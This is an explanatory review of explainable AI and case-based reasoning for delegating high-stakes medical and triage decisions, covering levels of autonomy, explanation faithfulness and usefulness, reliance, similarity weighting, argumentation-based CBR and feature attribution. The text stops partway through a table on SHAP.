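# Explainable AI and case-based reasoning for delegating high-stakes medical decisions

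## What does it mean to hand a medical decision to an AI, and what is an explanation for?

Explainable AI is research that tries to give people usable accounts of why an AI system produced a given output. Clinicians need such accounts because they must answer for decisions that software now helps to make, such as recognising a cardiac arrest during an emergency call or choosing which of several wounded people to treat first. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting what people did in them, so a clinician can inspect those cases as the reasons for its answer. Researchers in both areas want the person responsible to be able to judge, often within seconds, whether to accept the AI's choice.

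Suppose a medic reaches three casualties after an explosion. One has a leg wound that is bleeding fast, and a tourniquet would probably save him. Another is unconscious with a head injury and will probably die even with treatment. The third is a soldier from her own unit, whose chest wound she has already begun to dress. A tablet receiving sensor readings from all three shows a recommendation to leave the chest wound and treat the leg. She has about half a minute. She can follow the recommendation, ignore it, or look for the reason behind it, but looking takes some of that time.

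### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI the authority to make a decision, wholly or within set limits, instead of only asking its advice. The operator is the clinician, medic or dispatcher who must use, check or hand over that decision. The medic's tablet only advises, but a hospital or an army could give the same software more authority. The software could propose a decision that takes effect once the operator approves it, or one that takes effect unless she vetoes it in time. It could also assign the last stretcher on the evacuation helicopter without anyone reviewing the choice.

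American medicine has an official vocabulary close to this. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by what its output does. Assistive software supplies data that a clinician must interpret. Augmentative software derives a score or a category, such as a risk index. Autonomous software draws its own conclusions, at three levels. At Level I, a clinician implements or rejects the software's recommendation. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, it starts treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. Even then, a physician must review its performance, typically over many interventions, so the scheme has no level for decisions that nobody oversees.

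Practice is already moving along this scale. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in Utah limited to eight topical acne medicines. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10 per cent of them each month, so as many as 90 per cent may go out without human review. The pilot has no veto stage, because the pharmacy already has the prescription by the time of the weekly review.

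Limits on what an AI may do matter as much as the kind of review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers a different pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions but may not issue new ones or change a treatment plan. About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

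How much authority a system has is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can require a very capable system to ask before each step or let a modest one run alone on a narrow task. Explainability is separate from both, because an opaque model might only give advice, while a fully transparent one might act alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) criticizes many arguments for explainable medical AI for confusing a system nobody can explain with one that decides automatically.

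The formal degree of delegation can also overstate the operator's control. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, uses the phrase "soft delegation" for AI that officially only advises but still steers a clinician's attention and narrows the options she considers. Time pressure also limits control. A medic with both hands on a wound can make little use of a thirty-second window to veto the AI's decision, even if the protocol counts that window as human control.

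### Decisions with an answer and decisions without one

Suppose a caller describes a collapsed man to an emergency dispatcher, and an AI monitoring the line flags a cardiac arrest. Within minutes, an ambulance crew will find out whether the flag was right. After a thousand calls, anyone can count the AI's misses and false alarms.

Nothing comparable happens with the three casualties. If the medic treats the leg and the soldier with the chest wound dies, she learns the result of her choice but not whether it was wrong, and two experienced colleagues might still disagree about it a year later. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment, the US military research agency's programme on AI for triage. It calls such decisions difficult, meaning that trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and the choice involves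 uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. Researchers usually test an AI by comparing its outputs with an answer key, but they can't write one when people disagree about the answers. DARPA points to a partial solution from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies. Researchers there check whether the line an algorithm draws falls within the range of lines that experts draw.

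Experts who disagree about triage often do so in recognisable ways. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes several decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how a person makes hard choices. A medic high in utilitarianism tries to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from someone with poor odds. One who values continuing care stays with the patient already under treatment. One high in fairness gives no extra weight to a comrade. The tablet's recommendation fits the first and third of these tendencies but goes against the second, so a good medic could refuse it without anyone having made a factual mistake.

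Most triage decisions involve both facts and priorities. Whether the leg wound will kill within five minutes is a question of fact, even if no one on the scene can be sure of the answer. How much that danger should weigh against leaving a chest wound half-dressed depends on priorities.

An explanation should therefore help people catch errors and, when a decision depends on priorities, show them which priority settled it. For the cardiac arrest flag, the dispatcher needs help catching an error. The explanation might point to a few seconds of gasping breath on the line, which she can listen for herself. For the casualties, the medic also needs help checking facts, such as whether the tablet is right about the blood loss. But she also needs to see which priority settled the order, so that she can tell whether she would stand behind it. Even an accurate list of pulse rates and blood pressures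 doesn't show her that priority.

### Plausible, faithful and useful

Broadly, an explanation is any account of how or why a system produced its output. A justification is the reasons offered for a decision, whether or not those reasons produced it. A surgeon who operates on a hunch and afterwards cites the guideline has justified the operation without explaining how she chose it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion as one of several purposes of explanation. Others include helping the listener understand a problem better for future decisions and checking that the person explaining has understood it.

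*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince their human readers, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Its example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a system in which a second component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about the first component's decisions. Suppose the medic's tablet runs such a system, and the ranking model has picked up a quirk in its training data that makes it favour whichever casualty the medic entered first. The text component, trained on reasons that medics give, prints "rapid pulse and heavy bleeding, treat immediately". That may be true of the patient, but it isn't why the model ranked the patient first, and on the next call the same quirk may put a sprained wrist at the top of the list.

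An explanation can also be accurate but unusable, and this failure is easier to overlook. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that shows the weights of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Those weights are exactly what determined the output, but no medic could check a recommendation against several thousand of them, even in an afternoon.

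People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers have to use indirect tests instead, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can differ across tasks and models. The problem is more pressing with language models, because they write fluent reasons for almost anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training them on human approval may make their explanations less faithful.

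Usefulness is a third quality. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures it by how much an explanation improves the expected quality of decisions. In its example, a physician must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and doing nothing scores ε, a value between the two. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy's expected score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so she should order one when *p* is greater than ε. If ε is 0.3, an explanation that raises her estimate of *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 may reassure her, but she would have ordered the biopsy anyway. An explanation that lowers her estimate from 0.4 to 0.2 changes her decision, and it is useful if such changes improve her decisions on average.

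Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the patient's data and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, because it contains no new information about the patient. Such explanations are useful only because of human limits. A medic with half a minute to act cannot take in every sensor reading or recall how often each pattern of readings ended in death, so an explanation can help by showing her what the data already contained.

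This measure requires a true state of the world and a way to score actions against it. The cardiac arrest call has both. In the triage case there is a true state (who would survive which treatment), but the experts disagree about the scoring. Guo and colleagues allow for an unknown scoring rule by testing a whole class of rules. This can show that an explanation helps under many different priorities, but not which priorities the medic should hold.

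Fok and Weld propose a narrower test. They argue that an explanation helps with a single decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Their example is a maze, where finding a way through is slow but anyone can check a highlighted path by tracing it. By this standard, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the software found the path, because the person can see that the path works. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme example of an explanation that is useful but unfaithful. They imagine a display that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this display, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

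Yet Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge believes it reflects how a model assessed a defendant. How much this matters seems to depend on how much authority the operator hands over. If she can check a single piece of advice on the spot, an unfaithful explanation does no harm when it leads her to the right evidence. But if she is deciding whether to let the system act alone on the next thousand patients, she has to predict its behaviour in cases nobody will check, so a false account of how it works is dangerous.

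### Trust, reliance and when reliance is warranted

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is observable behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that either can occur without the other. A clinician may trust a system because it usually agrees with her, without ever assessing its advice. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway because she has no alternative. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't establish whether anyone relied on the AI at the right moments.

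Where a decision has an answer, four outcomes are possible:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

A dispatcher who sends no ambulance because the AI missed a cardiac arrest has over-relied on the AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of under-reliance in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to the patient's death.

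The table leaves out what the operator would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter count that starts from the person's first decision. A person over-relies only if she was right at first, the AI was wrong, and she then changed her mind. A dispatcher who had already made the same mistake as the AI doesn't count as over-relying, because the advice didn't change her decision.

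Relying on an AI only when it is right doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, one 80 per cent accurate alone and the other 50 per cent, who work with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both always recognise when the AI is right and follow it, and otherwise solve the problem themselves. They rely on the AI equally well, but the first ends up 82 per cent accurate (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second 55 per cent.

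Grading reliance by results has a deeper problem. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart beforehand. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given what the person could know at the time. Reliance that passes this test is warranted even when the result is bad. The person's estimate of who will do better may rest on the AI's track record alone or also on features of the particular case. Rules for dividing cases between an AI and a person depend on the same kind of estimate.

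For the order of the three casualties, neither standard works as it stands, because nobody can say which row of the table applies, and "likely to do better" assumes a score that the experts don't share. The medic can still rely on the system badly, either by accepting a wrong estimate of blood loss, which is ordinary over-reliance, or by accepting priorities she would have refused had she seen them. In the Moment starts from the second danger. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, takes trust to mean a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and looks to human characteristics such as risk tolerance where engineers would usually look to error rates. But willingness is an attitude, and a medic may willingly delegate to a system that matches her priorities but assesses the wound incorrectly.

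## How does case-based reasoning reach a decision and justify it?

Case-based reasoning shows the operator an earlier patient, what a medic did for that patient and, in a good record, what happened next. She can inspect all of this without knowing how the software works. Doctors also reason this way without software. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier, and who reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They assume that important symptoms prompted the memory and not, say, the patient's hair colour, and most of the method's problems come from this assumption.

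### The four steps

Case-based reasoning grew out of research on human memory. In the early 1980s Roger Schank at Yale developed a theory in which people handle new situations by recalling old ones. Janet Kolodner, a member of his group, then built CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Aamodt and Plaza count CYRUS as the first case-based reasoner, and their description of the process as a four-step cycle became the standard one.

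The system *retrieves* the stored case or cases most like the new one. It *reuses* the old decision, copying it or adapting it to the differences. Someone then has to *revise* the proposal by trying it out or asking an expert, and repairing whatever fails. Last, the system *retains* what may help later, usually by adding the new case to the case base.

When there are only a few fixed options, such as treating a casualty now or later, reuse can mean copying the earlier decision, but treatment plans need to be adapted. If a medic stopped the earlier casualty's bleeding with a tourniquet on the thigh, and the new casualty is bleeding from the groin, where a tourniquet won't fit, the software needs medical knowledge to change the plan. Medical decisions commonly call for such adaptation, as López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues note in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based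 reasoning*, a review of the field.

CASEY, an early system that Phyllis Koton built at MIT to diagnose heart failure, stored in each case the patient's findings, the diagnosis, and a causal explanation linking the findings to the state of the heart. For a new patient, it retrieved a similar case, checked whether the old explanation still held, and used rules to adjust it where the two patients differed. If that failed, it ran a full causal model of the disease, which was slower, and stored the answer as a new case. CASEY could therefore offer both a precedent and a medical reason why the precedent applied, whereas a case base that stores only vital signs and decisions can offer only the precedent.

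### Similarity depends on the weights

To find the nearest case, the software needs a measure of nearness. López de Mántaras and colleagues describe the common one. The software scores the similarity of two patients on each feature separately, from 0 to 1, and then takes a weighted average:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the similarity on the first feature, *w*₁ is that feature's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the software measures the difference between two patients on a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity is 1 minus the difference.

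Suppose the medic's tablet compares a new casualty with two earlier ones. Medics treated casualty A at once and left casualty B to wait.

| Feature | Weight | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Breathing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Consciousness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The similarity to A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. The similarity to B is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.77. A is more similar, so the tablet recommends treating the new casualty at once and shows A as the reason.

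If the weights change to 0.3 for blood pressure, 0.3 for breathing and 0.4 for consciousness, the similarity to A falls to 0.71 and the similarity to B rises to 0.85. The tablet now recommends waiting and shows B as the reason, although nothing about the three patients has changed. Starting from the original weights, moving just 0.03 from blood pressure to consciousness is enough to put B ahead.

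So the weights need their own justification, which the retrieved case doesn't provide. An expert or the user can set them, or software can learn them from data, which requires choosing what to optimize. López de Mántaras and colleagues report experiments in which learning the weights to reduce the cost of wrong decisions led to lower costs than learning them for accuracy alone. That difference matters in triage, where missing a fatal bleed is far worse than treating a bruise too early. But someone has to judge how bad each mistake is, and experts disagree about this when decisions are difficult.

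A weight can also mix facts with priorities. A heavy weight on consciousness might reflect evidence that unconscious casualties respond differently to treatment, or a policy of spending less effort on people with poor odds. A medic who sees "consciousness: 0.4" can't tell what it reflects, so she doesn't know whether to check it against the medical literature or her own values. Some designers at least display the weights. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, by Rauch, Addison and colleagues, describes a triage system built for DARPA's In the Moment programme. The system's justifications list the context, the factors for and against a decision, and the weight of each factor.

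### What a retrieved case can justify

When a system copies its decision from the nearest case, showing that case is a faithful explanation because the case determined the output. Fluent text that a second component writes afterwards may not reflect how the decision was made. But showing only the nearest case is incomplete, because a medic who sees only casualty A doesn't learn what weights the system used or that casualty B scored only 0.02 worse.

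Showing cases to the operator has a decent psychological justification. According to López de Mántaras and colleagues, people tend to recall past situations by surface resemblance, but find it easy to compare two situations once they can see both. Software could search for similar cases and leave the comparing to the operator.

The case she sees determines what she can conclude from the comparison. The nearest precedent supports a claim of consistency, because somebody made the same decision for a similar patient. McSherry, who co-wrote the review, has argued that a precedent alone is less informative to the user than designers expect, and that the system should add the points for and against its conclusion. Similarity can even mislead. Suppose A and the new casualty both have strong, regular breathing, which counts against treating either first. That shared feature raises the similarity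 score and so appears to strengthen the advice to treat at once, although it is medical evidence against that advice.

The most similar case may not be the most persuasive one either. Doyle and colleagues proposed showing a case that lies between the new patient and the decision boundary, the point at which the advice would change. For example, the argument for treating a casualty immediately is stronger if medics immediately treated an earlier patient with better blood pressure than if that patient had been worse off. The evidence is mixed. The review reports an experiment in which people generally found such cases more compelling than the nearest one. In a later study, participants preferred such cases for decisions about admitting patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for estimating whether drinkers were over the legal limit.

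If the tablet also showed B, a case with the opposite decision to A, the medic would see that the choice was close and that the two precedents differ most on consciousness and blood pressure. She could then check both in her patient.

A counterfactual case also shows what would have changed the advice. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives the example of an 80 kg man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach and is over the limit for driving. A useful counterfactual is a man who is under the limit and differs only in having taken an hour and a half to drink the same amount. A poor one is a woman of the same weight who drank slightly more over three hours after a full meal. She is also under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four ways, so the reader can't tell which difference mattered.

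### Making cases that nobody recorded

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the new case in at most two features. They looked for good counterfactuals in 20 datasets that CBR researchers often use, comparing pairs of cases on opposite sides of each decision boundary. In nearly every dataset, under 1 per cent of the pairs met this standard, and most pairs differed in more than five features. Treating almost equal numbers as equal produced more good counterfactuals, but they usually remained rare.

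Their remedy is to build new counterfactuals by copying the pattern of the few that exist. They assume that a separate model, such as a neural network, makes the predictions and that the case base only explains them. In triage terms, the method would work like this:

1. Collect every pair of past casualties who received opposite decisions but differ in at most two features. One pair might match on breathing and consciousness and differ only in blood pressure.
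2. Find the pair containing the casualty most similar to the new one.
3. Make an artificial casualty who has the new casualty's breathing and consciousness, and the blood pressure of the other member of the pair.
4. Ask the model to decide the artificial case. If the decision flips, the counterfactual is ready.
5. If it doesn't flip, try the blood pressures of other real casualties who received the opposite decision, starting with the nearest, until one works or none are left.

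Across five datasets, about 11 per cent of cases on average had a good counterfactual to begin with. Copying from pairs raised this to just over 40 per cent, and the extra search in step 5 raised it to almost 94 per cent. Keane and Smyth did not test whether these counterfactuals helped people understand decisions better. They argue that the counterfactuals should be plausible because every value comes from a real case, but a combination of real values can still be implausible. For example, a normal blood pressure copied from a walking patient may make no sense in someone who has nearly stopped breathing.

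Counterfactuals can also enlarge a case base, which is useful because records of difficult triage decisions are scarce. In *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation*, also part of In the Moment, Sen, Mainali and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of generating cases on two datasets from military medical triage. They used an existing counterfactual method, a variant of it, and a method drawn from research on algorithmic recourse, which studies what people could change to get a different automated decision. They compared how many cases each method produced, how much those cases overlapped, what domain knowledge they involved and how accurate the resulting decisions were, and described the results as encouraging.

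Language models offer another source of cases. *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara et al., 2025) presents a framework that generates scenarios for testing language models on START, a standard method of sorting casualties. START assigns categories by fixed rules, so a generated case can come with a reliable answer, but difficult decisions have no such rules.

That limits what an artificial case can justify. As an explanation, it correctly shows the medic what the model would decide if the blood pressure were different. But once it is in the case base, the system may retrieve it for the next casualty and present it as a precedent, even though no medic made that decision and no patient's outcome depended on it. A system that uses such cases should mark them as artificial wherever it shows them.

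### Cases that attack and defend a conclusion

A similarity score reduces all the evidence to one number. In 2016, Čyras, Satoh and Toni proposed an alternative called abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), in which cases with opposite outcomes count against each other. Each past case is a set of features with one of two outcomes, and it serves as an argument for its outcome. The designers also choose a default outcome and assign it to an empty case with no features.

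One case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and includes all of the other's features plus at least one more. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) describes each case as an exception to the ones it attacks. If several cases with the same outcome could attack a case, only the closest exceptions do. The software then removes every past case that has a feature the new patient lacks. It accepts every remaining case that nothing attacks and rejects the cases those attack. Next, it accepts any case whose attackers have all been rejected, and it repeats these steps until nothing changes. If the default case is accepted, the patient gets the default outcome. Otherwise, she gets the opposite one.

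Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, give a small example. A tool rates people's health as good or poor, and assumes poor unless something argues otherwise. It has three past patients:

- one who exercised and ate well, in good health
- one who slept well, in good health
- one who had an infection, in poor health

A new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. The tool excludes the sleep case because nobody has recorded that she sleeps well. The exercise-and-diet case attacks the default, and nothing attacks that case, so the tool rates her health as good. The infection case doesn't affect the rating, because it doesn't include exercise and diet and so can't be an exception to them.

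A clinician might object that an infection matters more than exercise. Gould and colleagues' method lets her put infection and sleep in a higher group than exercise and diet, and the software compares cases on the higher group first. The infection case now attacks the exercise-and-diet case, the default survives, and the verdict changes to poor health. Her ranking determines the answer, as the weights did for the three casualties, but a colleague can read and dispute a ranking in words more easily than a weight of 0.4.

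They tested the method on data from BrainWear, a study of patients with a primary brain tumour who wore activity monitors on their wrists and filled in questionnaires about their health. The method had to predict whether the disease was progressing, as judged by the next MRI scan or the patient's death. The ranking put activity data above questionnaire answers. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

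| Method | Activity and questionnaires | With past progression added |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Earlier versions of AA-CBR | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| AA-CBR with ranked features | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The ranked version also caught more of the progressing tumours in the first test, 79 per cent compared with 63 per cent for the decision tree and 50 per cent for nearest neighbours, though it still missed about one in five. A cruder way of building the same ranking into AA-CBR scored only 0.60, so the benefit depends on how designers encode a priority as well as whether they include one. The results may also come from few patients, since the version of the paper with an appendix (2024) cites a BrainWear report that covered 42. The experiment measured only predictions and did not ask oncologists whether they could follow the argument.

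The rules of the argument can also change the decision. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni, 2025) describes a patient who eats plenty of fruit and drinks plenty of water, but takes in too many calories and often eats fatty food. Under the original rules, one of four relevant past cases has no route to the default and so no influence, and the system calls the diet healthy. If cases with the same outcome can also support each other, that case gains influence and the system calls the diet unhealthy. The paper proves that the new rules give every case a route to the default, as long as the default is the least specific case. It leaves for future work whether they classify patients more accurately.

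Other recent work relaxes the method's requirements. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) replaces all-or-nothing attacks with graded ones. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models for cases that nobody has broken down into lists of features, which include most medical notes.

### How people rate cases as explanations

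CBR researchers long assumed that people find cases convincing, but seldom tested this. An early experiment by Cunningham and colleagues supported the assumption. People found predictions about whether a drinker was over the limit much more convincing when they came with a similar case than with a rule.

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked which way of presenting cases works best. They recruited 110 people and analysed results from the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. Most were young, and 90 per cent had a background in science or engineering. In each trial, the participant entered details of someone's visit to a bar, and the system used a case base of 85 real drinkers to predict whether that person was over the limit.

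The experiment varied how the system found a case and what it displayed. Some participants filled in a form, while two other groups answered questions one at a time, in an order chosen to narrow the search. Gates and colleagues expected the questions to make retrieval more transparent and so raise participants' ratings of the explanation. Participants saw the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table or a text comparing it with the new one, or the nearest case together with the nearest case on the other side of the limit. They then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them assess the system's decision-making, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future.

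Revealing the retrieval process had no significant effect on any rating. The type of display had a small effect, accounting for roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in ratings. Adding the opposite case lowered the ratings. On the first question, for example, the display with the opposite case scored about 0.4 points below the table of similarities (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.68). The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another.

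These results don't show that designers should hide opposite cases. Gates and colleagues chose the trials so that about half the predictions were wrong, and did not tell the participants. When a system is wrong that often, an explanation that makes people less convinced may help them. The averages don't show whether participants mainly doubted the incorrect predictions, but there is a hint in an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, which found that opposite cases had little benefit overall, except when people already thought the recommendation was incorrect. The participants in *Cases are King* gave ratings but made no decisions, so the study measured how plausible the explanations seemed, not whether they were useful.

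The retrieval result also may not carry over to more complex fields. Participants already knew roughly how drink, food and time combine, so they could judge for themselves whether two drinkers were alike. The system also weighted all features equally, so there were no unusual weights to discover. A medic comparing two chest wounds with a 0.02 difference in their scores has a harder judgment to make, and Gates and colleagues expect explanations of similarity to help in more complex fields like this.

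### Similarity that the operator shares

The problem gets worse when a neural network measures similarity, because it may rely on patterns that people don't notice or can't see. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested this with photographs of butterflies and moths and with chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. Their networks classified about 97 per cent of the images correctly, but images that a network treated as similar often looked quite different to people.

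To correct this, they collected human judgements in threes. A participant saw a reference image and two others, and chose which of the two looked more like the reference. This produced 4,000 judgements for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They then trained a network on two goals at once, by minimising

*λ* × (classification error) + (1 − *λ*) × (sum of max(*d*(*r*, *a*) − *d*(*r*, *b*) + 1, 0))

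In the second part, *r* is the reference image, *a* is the image people found more similar to it, *b* is the other image, and *d* is the distance between two images inside the network. The penalty is zero only when *a* is at least 1 closer to *r* than *b* is. With *λ* at 0.5, the network has to both classify well and arrange the images roughly as people would.

In the main test, laypeople saw a new image and the nearest example from each category, but not the network's prediction, and chose a category for the image.

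| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.5% correct | 63.8% correct |
| Random choice within each category | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

Examples from the ordinary network were worse than random ones for the insects, and no better for the X-rays. A case can therefore accurately show what the network treats as similar and still mislead the person looking at it. The new training produces large gains, but the reason isn't entirely clear. When people compared the two networks' examples from the correct category, they preferred the new ones only about 53 per cent of the time for insects and 52 per cent for X-rays, and the X-ray result could easily be chance. The improvement may come mainly from better examples of the wrong category, which that comparison left out.

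Liu and colleagues also distinguish justification from persuasion. A designer could use one network to make the prediction and another, trained only to imitate human perception, to pick a convincing case. That case would be unrelated to how the first network reached its answer. Liu and colleagues also tested a display that showed the nearest example from the predicted category and the most distant one from the other category. People's accuracy on the X-rays rose to 90 per cent, but only because the network was usually right. When the network is wrong, the display pushes people towards the wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues advise against using it.

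Nobody knows yet how far these results apply to clinicians. Radiologists have learned to ignore similarities that laypeople notice and to see others that laypeople miss, so training on laypeople's judgements might make the examples worse for radiologists. The judgements can also reflect the biases of the people who gave them, or biases in the set of patients whose images they compared.

### Gaps and errors in the case base

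Even with a similarity measure that everyone accepts, a case base can fail on patients unlike those it contains. Suppose it holds only blast injuries and the new casualty has breathed in a nerve agent. The software will still return the most similar blast case. A minimum similarity score can stop it from offering a clearly dissimilar precedent, but doesn't help if the records lack the feature that distinguishes the two cases. Nerve agents shrink the pupils, and if nobody recorded pupil size, the two casualties may look almost identical.

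Maintaining a case base can also create gaps in it. Designers delete cases because large case bases take longer to search, but López de Mántaras and colleagues warn that a careless deletion may remove the only case that covers a particular problem. Researchers have developed ways to identify and keep such cases.

Past decisions may also have been wrong. If medics in one unit tended to treat their own comrades first, the system will recommend doing so again and cite real precedents as justification. One established way to clean a case base is to remove cases whose decisions differ from those in similar cases. This works well for typing errors, but for difficult decisions it would also remove dissenting decisions that medics made for good reasons, making it look as though medics agreed more than they did.

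Outcomes would help separate good precedents from bad ones, but many case bases don't include them. López de Mántaras and colleagues note that most systems store only the problem and the solution, on the unstated assumption that the solution worked. Aamodt and Plaza point out that the result of a medical treatment may take from a few hours to several months to appear, and say the system must mark the case as unevaluated until then. A medic who hands a casualty over to a helicopter crew may never hear what happened, so a triage case could remain unevaluated permanently.

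A recorded outcome also covers only the option the medic took. If casualty B waited and lived, waiting may have been safe, or B may have been lucky. Whether it was right to make B wait also depended on who else needed treatment at the time, which a record of B's blood pressure, breathing and consciousness leaves out.

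## How are explanations made for models that do not reason from cases?

Most medical AI keeps no case base. A neural network makes predictions from a patient's readings using many numbers it learned in training, not records of past patients that a clinician could look up. Developers usually explain such a model with extra software that runs after the model makes its prediction. This software produces a simplified account of the model, which somebody has to check for accuracy.

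*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical example, a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions. The network uses 55 features recorded over time to estimate how likely a ward patient is to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The paper explains the network's predictions with feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules, which each give a clinician different information about the same patient.

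### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

A much simpler model might use only two findings, low blood pressure and high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. It predicts a 10 per cent risk of death with neither finding, 30 per cent with low blood pressure alone, 20 per cent with high lactate alone and 60 per cent with both. A new patient with both therefore has a predicted risk 50 percentage points above the 10 per cent baseline. To divide those points between the findings, the software adds the findings one at a time, in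 every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| Lactate first | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Blood pressure gets 30 points and lactate 20, which sum to 50. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the general formula, which does the same averaging for any number of features:

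*φ*(*j*) = sum over all *S* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *j*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction based on *S* alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With 55 features, an exact calculation for each feature would require about 18 quadrillion sets, so software has to approximate.

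Brown and colleagues used a related method called Integrated Gradients. It compares the patient with a baseline, which in their study was the median of 100 randomly chosen admissions. It changes the baseline readings into the patient's in small steps and adds up how much the prediction responds to each reading along the way. For one patient, the oxygen she was receiving about 26 hours after admission raised the predicted risk far more than the average reading did.

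Attributions help an operator decide what to recheck. If the blood pressure cuff was loose and blood pressure added 30 of the score's 50 extra points, she should doubt the score.

They say much less about what would happen if a finding changed. In the example, the findings add 20 and 10 points separately but 50 together, and the method splits the extra 20 equally between them. If the patient's blood pressure were normal, the prediction would fall by 40 points, not 30. Very different models can even produce the same attributions:

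| | Neither finding | Low blood pressure only | High lactate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
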